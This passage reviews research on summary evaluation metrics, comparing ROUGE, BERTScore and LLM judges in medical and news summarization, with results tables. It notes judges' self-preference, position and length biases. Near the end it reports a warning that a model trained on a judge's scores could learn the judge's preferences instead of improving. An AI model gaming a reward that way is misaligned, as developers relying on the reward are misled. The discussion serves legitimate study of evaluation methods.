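| Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Conciseness | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
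| Coherence | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Grammar | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Absence of hallucinations | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

ROUGE-1's correlation with relevance ratings falls from 0.94 on model averages to 0.44 on single summaries. That is still useful for a first sorting of good and bad summaries, but the correlation with hallucinations on single summaries is close to zero. Models with higher ROUGE-1 did hallucinate less on average, so the metric might be adequate for choosing a model, but a doctor could not use it to identify which summary contains an invented diagnosis.

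Some of the errors were serious. One summary added alcohol abuse that wasn't in the record. Another gave a body temperature of 39.0 °C instead of 36.6 °C, turning a normal reading into a high fever.

### Four models at the ends of a ranking

*A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026) compared 62 methods on 1,000 abstracts from 20 journals. The references were the "highlights", short bullet points that authors write for the journal. The researchers ranked the methods by combining word-overlap metrics, metrics of similarity in meaning, and faithfulness checkers.

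Eight professionals in biomedical research and drug discovery then rated summaries that the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked models had written of 20 articles. The raters did not know which model had written each summary.

| Model | Place in ranking | Coherence | Fluency | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | top two | 4.83 | 4.86 | 4.07 | 4.56 |
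| Mistral Small 2506 | top two | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.09 | 4.59 |
| mT5 XLSum | bottom two | 3.20 | 3.67 | 1.54 | 2.17 |
| BigBird-Pegasus | bottom two | 2.08 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

The experts rated the Mistral models higher, as the metrics did, and agreed well with each other. But this was an easy test, because the gap in informativeness is about 2.5 points on a five-point scale, which almost any metric would detect. The two Mistral models appear to be the same release, run once locally and once through the company's service, so the experts effectively compared three models. The study does not report a correlation between ROUGE alone and the ratings, and it has no expert ratings for the 58 methods in between, where a researcher would most need help choosing.

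The experts also saw the highlights while they rated informativeness, which may have raised their agreement with the metrics, as in the news studies.

### Conclusions of medical reviews

An earlier study found almost no agreement, even though its annotators also worked from the reference. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) examined six systems, most of them entries in a 2022 contest. Each system was given the abstracts of the studies cited in a Cochrane review, which pools the evidence on a medical question, and wrote a conclusion for the review. The review's original conclusion was the reference.

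Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine, neither of them a clinician, compared 597 summaries with their references. They checked whether each summary matched its reference on the patients, treatment, outcome, effect of the treatment and strength of the claims. They also rated fluency. ROUGE's correlations with these judgments on individual summaries were all between −0.04 and 0.01.

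Noisy judgments explain part of this. On a sample they both rated, the two annotators often disagreed about whether the outcomes matched (Cohen's kappa of 0.24). But they agreed well on the direction of the effect (kappa of 0.78 for the machine summaries and 0.85 for the references), yet ROUGE's correlation with whether the directions matched was only 0.01.

Five people with experience in biomedical language processing also compared pairs of summaries and chose the one closer in content to the reference. The published ranks give a Spearman correlation of 0.03 between their combined ranking of the six systems and the ROUGE ranking. The system they ranked first came fifth on ROUGE, and the one they ranked last came second. For agreement on patients, treatment and outcome, the correlation was −0.66. With six systems, this is not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that ROUGE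 favors worse systems. The 0.94 correlation was also weak evidence that ROUGE favors better systems.

Stock phrases probably contributed to the failure. Review conclusions often contain wording like "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", and the systems had learned it from their training data. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, far more often than in the references.

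Suppose the reference is "There is insufficient evidence to support the use of metformin in women with gestational diabetes". A summary that reads "There is insufficient evidence to support the use of aspirin in men with heart failure" names the wrong drug, patients and disease. Eleven of its 15 words still match, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 11/(15 + 15) = 0.73. A summary that differs from the reference only in saying "strong" instead of "insufficient" scores 0.93, but it recommends a treatment that the review does not support.

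Wang and colleagues also tried a metric that extracts only the patients, treatments and outcomes from both texts and counts the matches. It had a correlation of 0.36 with the annotators' judgments of those elements. Ignoring the stock phrases evidently helps, although this metric didn't detect reversed effects either.

The difference from the Moscow results fits the pattern in news. Average ROUGE scores agreed with professionals' average ratings when some models included much more of the requested content than others and none had trained on the references. ROUGE failed when all the systems had learned the same phrasing and the quality of a summary depended on a few words. It could not identify the individual summaries with false content in either study. Two studies with six systems each can't establish that these conditions caused the difference, but the conditions are worth checking before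 relying on a ROUGE ranking in medicine.

### When the physician's summary is wrong

ROUGE treats the reference summary as correct, but the busy physicians who write references make mistakes. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, had ten physicians compare summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts, without knowing which was which. Five radiologists judged radiology reports, and five hospital physicians judged patients' questions and progress notes. Across all tasks and questions, the physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two equal in 45%.

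The expert summaries were also the references, and they contained more errors than GPT-4's. The researchers found invented information in 12% of the expert summaries and 5% of GPT-4's. Some experts had confused left and right. If an expert wrote "left" in a reference when the scan shows the right side, a correct summary loses a match.

Van Veen and colleagues report correlations of only about 0.2 between the metrics and the physicians' judgments. They tested whether physicians had a weaker preference, in either direction, when a summary more closely resembled the expert's. Even a high correlation would therefore not have shown that summaries with higher scores were better.

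Professionals prefer human summaries in some studies but not in others. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a scoping review, argues that the design of Van Veen and colleagues' study doesn't support their claim that models outperform experts. Lozano and colleagues found that headache specialists rated their colleagues' literature summaries more useful than GPT-4o's, at 8.14 versus 6.60 out of 10. But in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians preferred a model's one-line summary in 50 of 99 cases and a physician's in 38. The model also scored 0.78 points higher for accuracy.

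An error in the reference can mislead human judges as well. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system around an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize the hospital stays of bypass patients. Its ROUGE-1 score of 0.528 was the highest of the seven systems they tested on these patients. Fifteen heart surgeons rated ten of its summaries, each next to the physician's own, and knew which one the system had written.

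The surgeons gave the system an average of 3.56 out of 5 for correctness, but 35 of their 150 ratings were a 1 or a 2. In 26 of those 35, the apparent problem was a wrong date, given as the number of days after surgery. The researchers checked the dates against the patients' records and found errors in four of the ten physician notes but none in the system's ten summaries. Some surgeons had apparently marked the system down for contradicting a mistaken reference, and ROUGE would have lowered its score for much the same reason.

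The surgeons rated only this system, so the study can't show whether they would have ranked the seven systems as ROUGE did. A fine-tuned model had a lower ROUGE-1 (0.477) but a much better score (44.4 to 30.8) from a checker that compares the summary with the patient's data.

### Language models as judges of clinical text

Some researchers have replaced ROUGE with an LLM judge. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a small OpenAI model rated summaries of health records on nine qualities. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' scores, where 1 would mean identical scores. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the clinicians.

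*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* examined answers instead of summaries. Physicians' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with ROUGE-L and 0.76 with a GPT-4 judge. Both methods used the same reference answers, so the references can't explain the difference. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 agreed fairly well with people on coverage (0.63) and factual accuracy (0.55) when it had the papers' abstracts to check against, but its coherence scores correlated only weakly with theirs.

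Baumgärtel and colleagues used a panel of three judges from different companies, whose median scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the experts' ratings. A single expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the other experts' ratings. But half of the summaries came from very good models and half from very bad ones, and agreement was much lower within one model's summaries. The judges also barely distinguished the four qualities, since their scores for one quality correlated almost as well with the experts' ratings of another, at 0.85.

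The panel's ranking of all 62 methods had a correlation of 0.75 with the word-overlap metrics and 0.09 with the faithfulness checkers. The checkers gave top ranks to methods that copy sentences from the abstract. No expert rated those methods, so we don't know whether professionals would also have ranked them highly.

The small open models that a hospital can run on its own computers did worse. Borisov and colleagues tested six of them as judges and report a coefficient of concordance with the experts of up to 0.76 for relevance. For two sets of ratings, this coefficient is 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 0.76 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only about 0.52. One judge rated the completeness of the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults each time.

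Vasilev and colleagues tested two judges on the summaries by Qwen3 32B, in which the experts had found nine hallucinations. Each judge detected two. The judges caught the invented alcohol abuse in another model's summary, but missed the false temperature of 39.0 °C.

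## Language models as judges of summaries

On the SummEval data, scores from an LLM judge using GPT-4 agreed with the experts' ratings far better than ROUGE scores did. But LLM judges tend to favor longer summaries, summaries in a certain position in the prompt, and text written by language models. In a 2026 study where readers asked their own questions, neither ROUGE nor the LLM judges reliably predicted which summary a reader would choose.

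### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

BERTScore came before LLM judges and still needs a reference summary. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues explain its purpose in *BERTScore* (2019) with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 1/(4 + 4) = 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" means something else but shares two words, so its ROUGE-1 is higher, at 2 × 2/(4 + 5) = 0.44.

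BERTScore uses a pretrained language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. Words with similar meanings usually have vectors that point in similar directions, so their cosine similarity is close to 1. To compute recall, BERTScore finds the most similar candidate token for each reference token and averages the similarities. If the highest similarities for the reference tokens "people", "like", "foreign" and "cars" were 0.80, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.98 (invented values), recall would be 0.87. Precision is the same average over the candidate tokens, each matched to its most similar reference token, and F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE.

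Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions, where it agreed with human judgments better than older metrics did. On the summaries in SummEval, it was much better than ROUGE-1 at ranking whole systems by informativeness, but its average across the four qualities was only slightly better on single summaries. BERTScore can match synonyms, but this doesn't help when the candidate and the reference contain different facts. Like ROUGE, it doesn't use the article being summarized.

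### How a judge produces a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later studies follow. The prompt starts with an instruction to rate one summary of a news article on one quality, followed by a definition of that quality. The definition of coherence, for example, says that a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be a "heap of related information". The prompt then lists evaluation steps, which the model itself wrote earlier from the instructions and the definition. It ends with the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score. Some researchers add a rubric that defines each score from 1 to 5.

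The steps that the model wrote for judging coherence include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points. That check measures informativeness, so the judge's coherence scores may reflect both qualities even though the prompt is only about coherence.

The simplest way to get a score is to read the number the model writes. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this with 17 open models and a short prompt, taking the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the output. But many summaries end up with the same score. Liu and colleagues found that models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number often dominates.

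Their solution uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible scores. If p(s) is the probability of score s, then

score = 1 · p(1) + 2 · p(2) + 3 · p(3) + 4 · p(4) + 5 · p(5)

Suppose the model gives a summary a 30% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 5. The summary's score is 0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8. If the chances of a 3 and a 5 are swapped, the score is 4.2. The most probable rating is 4 in both cases, so using only that rating would give both the same score. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 sampled ratings per summary.

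This weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with the experts from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) also found that weighted scores nearly always agreed significantly better with the SummEval ratings than the single most probable score.

### Agreement with the SummEval experts

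The table shows summary-level Spearman correlations with the expert ratings. UniEval is a smaller language model trained to answer questions such as "Is this a coherent summary?"

| Metric | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Informativeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
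| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 agreed with expert judgments better than ROUGE did on every quality. Its lead was smallest for informativeness, the quality that word overlap measures best. With a correlation of 0.51, it still ranks many individual summaries in the wrong order.

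The elaborate prompt contributed little. When the researchers asked GPT-4 only for a score from 1 to 5, without definitions or steps, the average correlation was still 0.48. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-3.5 reached only 0.40 with the full prompt. UniEval's result shows that a much smaller model can also do well with the right training.

G-Eval with GPT-4 was especially useful for judging faithfulness on XSum, where ROUGE is weakest. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with a separate set of human faithfulness ratings, compared with −0.01 for ROUGE-L.

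*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (Jain, Keshava and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model as a judge on CNN summaries by GPT-3, BRIO and T0 that ROUGE had ranked wrongly. The summaries came from the study by Goyal and colleagues. The judge's prompt contained four example summaries with human scores instead of a definition. Three annotators rated the summaries of 100 articles and gave GPT-3 an average of 4.80, BRIO 4.65 and T0 4.27. The judge ranked the three in the same order, with scores of 0.937, 0.929 and 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ROUGE-L ranked GPT-3 last.

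This is good evidence that a judge can avoid ROUGE's bias toward fine-tuned systems. But the judge was itself a version of GPT-3, so it could also have ranked GPT-3 first because of a bias toward its own style.

The choice of examples affected the scores too. On SummEval, the judge's correlation with faithfulness was 0.49 when the examples were chosen at random, but 0.30 when they came from across the whole scale. Nearly all SummEval summaries have high faithfulness ratings, so the random examples apparently led the judge to treat high scores as normal.

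### A preference for text by language models

Liu and colleagues also had their GPT-4 judge score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which annotators had already compared. On average, the judge scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher, even where the annotators had preferred the writer's. The researchers suggest that a model may use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it judges. But they note that the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so some of their preferences may have been close to chance.

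A judge may favor summaries written by its own underlying model. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) had several models score summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, including their own. The evaluators tended to give especially high scores to summaries from the model they were built on, more so when they had no reference summary.

A judge that gives its own summaries high scores isn't necessarily biased, because the summaries may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. The same problem affects *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which collected over 94,000 judgments comparing human summaries with language models' summaries. For all but one judge, the preference for the models' summaries grew as the ROUGE and BLEU overlap between the two kinds of summaries fell. Part of the material came from CNN/DailyMail, where readers also prefer language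 models' summaries to the references.

One correction is to use a judge from a different model family, or a panel of judges from several companies. This reduces the advantage of any one model, but it can't remove a preference for machine-written text that all the judges share. Detecting that preference requires comparing the judges' scores with human ratings.

### Position and length

When a language model compares two summaries, its choice may depend on their order in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and had four models judge the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the choice in up to 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if each choice were random.

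The judges favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first in the prompt and the second when it came last. *Blind to the Human Touch* found that larger models tended to prefer the last summary and smaller models the first. It also found a stronger position effect when the two summaries were more alike, which suggests that position matters most when a judge has little else to distinguish them. Zarei and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but the pairs with reversed choices in their data were only negligibly more similar than the others.

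Length also had a large effect. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, but only 57% after the researchers enforced a fixed length. Human raters show some of this preference too, but it becomes an error when the user has asked for a short summary. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), by Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, the judge gave the highest score to the model that most often broke a 100-word limit.

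Zarei and colleagues recommend controlling summary length, judging each pair in both orders, allowing ties and having the judge reflect on its decision. Their study measured whether judges were consistent with themselves. A judge could be consistent by choosing the worse summary in both orders, so the study doesn't show that these steps bring judges closer to human ratings.

### Polish and off-topic sentences

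A judge may also reward good style when the content is no better. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) altered summaries of scientific papers in known ways and checked how the scores changed. The two judges were Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for evaluation.

In two of the tests, Llama rewrote the summaries to make them longer or shorter without changing the information. Both judges gave higher average scores for coherence, fluency, informativeness and overall quality after either change, though some of the gains were below 5%. The scores probably rose because Llama's rewriting made the text smoother or more like other model-written text. A preference for length can't explain the gains, because the shorter versions also scored higher. ROUGE fell in both cases, as expected when the wording changes.

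In another test, the researchers added up to five sentences from unrelated papers. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell with every added sentence. Llama's coherence scores tended downward but fell in only 40% of the steps, and its informativeness scores tended to rise, as if any extra information were an improvement. This test is easy for ROUGE, since unrelated sentences make the text longer and add few matches.

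When the researchers rebuilt a summary one sentence at a time, the average ROUGE score tended to fall as the summaries became more complete, when it should have risen. This can't happen when a single summary is scored against its own full version, because precision stays at 1.00 while recall rises. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers chose the reference or averaged scores across documents. Llama's ratings of the separate qualities tended moderately upward, as they should, but rose in at most 13% of the steps.

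### Whether a summary meets a reader's needs

Cachola and colleagues propose judging a summary by its "information satisfaction", meaning whether it gives a particular reader the information that reader wanted. A single quality score can't be right for both a researcher who wants the methods and statistics of a vaccine study and a family doctor who wants to know what to tell patients.

Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates, described their background and asked questions from their own work. For each question, a program retrieved ten abstracts, and Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote one summary with the volunteer's background in the prompt and one without. The volunteer compared the four summaries in two first-round pairs and a final, and could reject both summaries in a pair. The volunteers made 420 comparisons over 140 questions.

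The table shows how well each score agreed with the readers' choices, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Score | Alpha |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | −0.03 |
| Prometheus as judge | −0.15 to 0.16, depending on the question |
| Llama 3.3 as judge | −0.18 to 0.05, depending on the question |

None of these scores would be useful for choosing a summary. ROUGE's slight lead means little, partly because its "reference" was just the titles of the retrieved papers. The judges did no better when their prompts included the reader's background. In one version, the judge listed what such a reader would need and checked how much of it the summary covered. Alpha was still negative with both models. Cachola and colleagues think the model's guess about a reader's needs may differ from what the reader wants.

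Llama also judged its own summaries. Readers chose DeepSeek's summary in 73% of the first-round comparisons between the two models, so if Llama favored its own summaries, it would have agreed with readers less often. The study did not test whether Llama had this bias. The models used as judges were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, which might do better.

### When every summary gets a high score

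Judges can fail to separate good models because they give nearly all of them top marks. Fahimi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. The models' average hallucination scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, differed by only 0.002. On three public datasets of long documents, five models' overall scores differed by at most 0.41 on a scale from 1 to 10.

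The scores fell sharply when the models had to summarize several documents in 100 words. The average hallucination score dropped by about five points out of ten, although the researchers attribute this to missing details rather than invented ones. The judge apparently counted omissions as false statements.

Their correction is to have a model list the facts in the source first and label each as a main point or a supporting detail. A summary's score is then

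(share of main facts included) × (1 − share of supporting facts included)

In their example, a summary that includes two of four main facts and one of three supporting facts scores 0.50 × 0.67 = 0.33. The models' scores on the contracts varied much more widely, from 0.16 to 0.50.

A wider spread doesn't make a ranking more accurate, and the researchers did not compare the new scores with people's preferences. The formula also gives a long summary that includes every fact in the source a score of zero, the same as one that includes none of the main facts. GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the eight models.

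### How rewording the prompt changes the scores

Two researchers can ask a language model judge the same question in different words and get different results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took prompts from published evaluations and used a language model to write four new versions of each. Human annotators checked that the versions described the same task. Five models then judged answers, conversations and summaries using these prompts.

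When the researchers ran the same prompt five times with almost no randomness, about 90% of the scores were identical, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.89. When they changed the prompt's wording, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's overall figure, or 0.40 according to the average in its main table. Ten freelance annotators given the differently worded prompts still had a kappa of 0.80.

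For SummEval, the researchers also checked whether the wording changed the ranking of four models. Kendall's tau between two rankings averaged 0.64, so about one of the six pairs of models switched order. The top model changed in two of four comparisons. ROUGE has a similar weakness, since its ranking of the SummEval systems changes with the choice of references.

Changing the wording shifted the average correlation with human scores by at most 0.02 on three datasets. A published correlation can therefore look stable even when many of the individual scores behind it change.

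Subasic and colleagues recommend running several versions of the prompt and using the score that more than half of them agree on. On one dataset, this majority score had a correlation of 0.63 with human scores, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. But for tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of cases had no majority. If the comparison left out these cases, which are likely the hardest, it probably made the method look better. None of the three datasets consists of news summaries.

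### Splitting the question into a checklist

Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, replace the single rating with a list of yes-or-no questions. A set of decision trees trained on human ratings then turns the answers into a score. They aim to test software automatically before release, when a company might require a coherence score of at least 4. This requires the score itself to be accurate, as well as the ranking.

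The method was tested on SummEval with four judges, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, each run five times. With ordinary prompts, two judges' scores differed by an average of 0.64 points on the five-point scale. With the checklist and the trained program, they differed by an average of 0.16. Repeated runs of the same judge were already very consistent and became only slightly more so.

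The smaller differences result partly from the training. A program that gave every summary a 4.7 would make the judges agree perfectly, and its error would be small for faithfulness and fluency, where most expert ratings are close to 5. Nguyen and Ghose warn that agreement must be considered together with accuracy. Their method had the smallest error on all four qualities, but they don't measure accuracy by correlation, so their result isn't directly comparable with G-Eval's.

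The training was necessary, however. Without it, when the researchers used the share of "yes" answers as the score, the error for coherence was larger than with an ordinary prompt. Readers can also use the checklist to see which questions lowered a score.

### Information that the reported score leaves out

When a language model judges a summary, its internal activity can predict expert ratings better than the score it gives. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the 1,600 SummEval summaries. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave its score and broke that activity down into separate features. They then trained a simple model, called a probe, to predict the experts' median rating from a few dozen of these features.

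The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between each prediction and the experts on 320 summaries that the probes had not trained on.

| Quality | Gemma 3, reported score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Informativeness | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

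The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, though the two gains for informativeness are within the margin of error. The probes had the advantage of learning from the experts' ratings, so the researchers also fitted the reported scores to those ratings. This improved the scores, but the probes still did better.

The values for fluency are probably negative because the SummEval summaries are all in lowercase and the judges, who had instructions to look for formatting problems, may have marked them down for this. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one rater is stricter than another. If the experts gave ten summaries a 5 and a judge gave all ten a 3, alpha would be −0.90. The low values could therefore come largely from strictness, which fitting the scores would partly correct.

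Haldar and colleagues can't show that the judges use these features to produce a score. The training and test data also share articles and summarization systems, which may improve the probes' results. The most useful features were mostly in the models' later layers. *Beyond Scores* (2026) likewise found that, in two smaller judges, the rating settled in a late layer. A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't use one on a closed model such as GPT-4.

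### What ROUGE still does better

ROUGE costs almost nothing to run. Testing G-Eval with GPT-4 on SummEval required 128,000 sampled ratings, 20 for each of four qualities in each of 1,600 summaries. At the price of GPT-5.2 in the *FaithLens* study, judging ten systems on one quality over the full CNN/DailyMail test set would cost about $1,500. This is cheap compared with human experts but too expensive for a developer who wants to test a system many times a day. A small open judge costs less, though it may agree less well with people.

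ROUGE also gives the same score every time, as long as the software, settings and references stay the same. Even with a fixed prompt and almost no randomness, about 10% of the judges' scores in the prompt study changed between runs. With more randomness, kappa between runs fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Companies also update their models, and Liu and colleagues warn that scores from different versions may not match. Researchers can avoid that problem by keeping a copy of an open model.

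ROUGE with a human-written reference doesn't use a language model, so its scores can't be biased toward the model that computes them. Such a bias matters most when a judge's scores are used as a training reward. Liu and colleagues warn that a model could then learn the judge's preferences instead of learning to write better summaries, as happened with other learned rewards. But ROUGE also favors systems that have learned the style of the references.

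It can be useful to run both methods because they have different biases. Fahimi and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with an LLM judge in four settings, and the two disagreed on the best model in all four. The comparison included no human preferences to show which choice was right, so a developer in that position would still need people to read some of the summaries.
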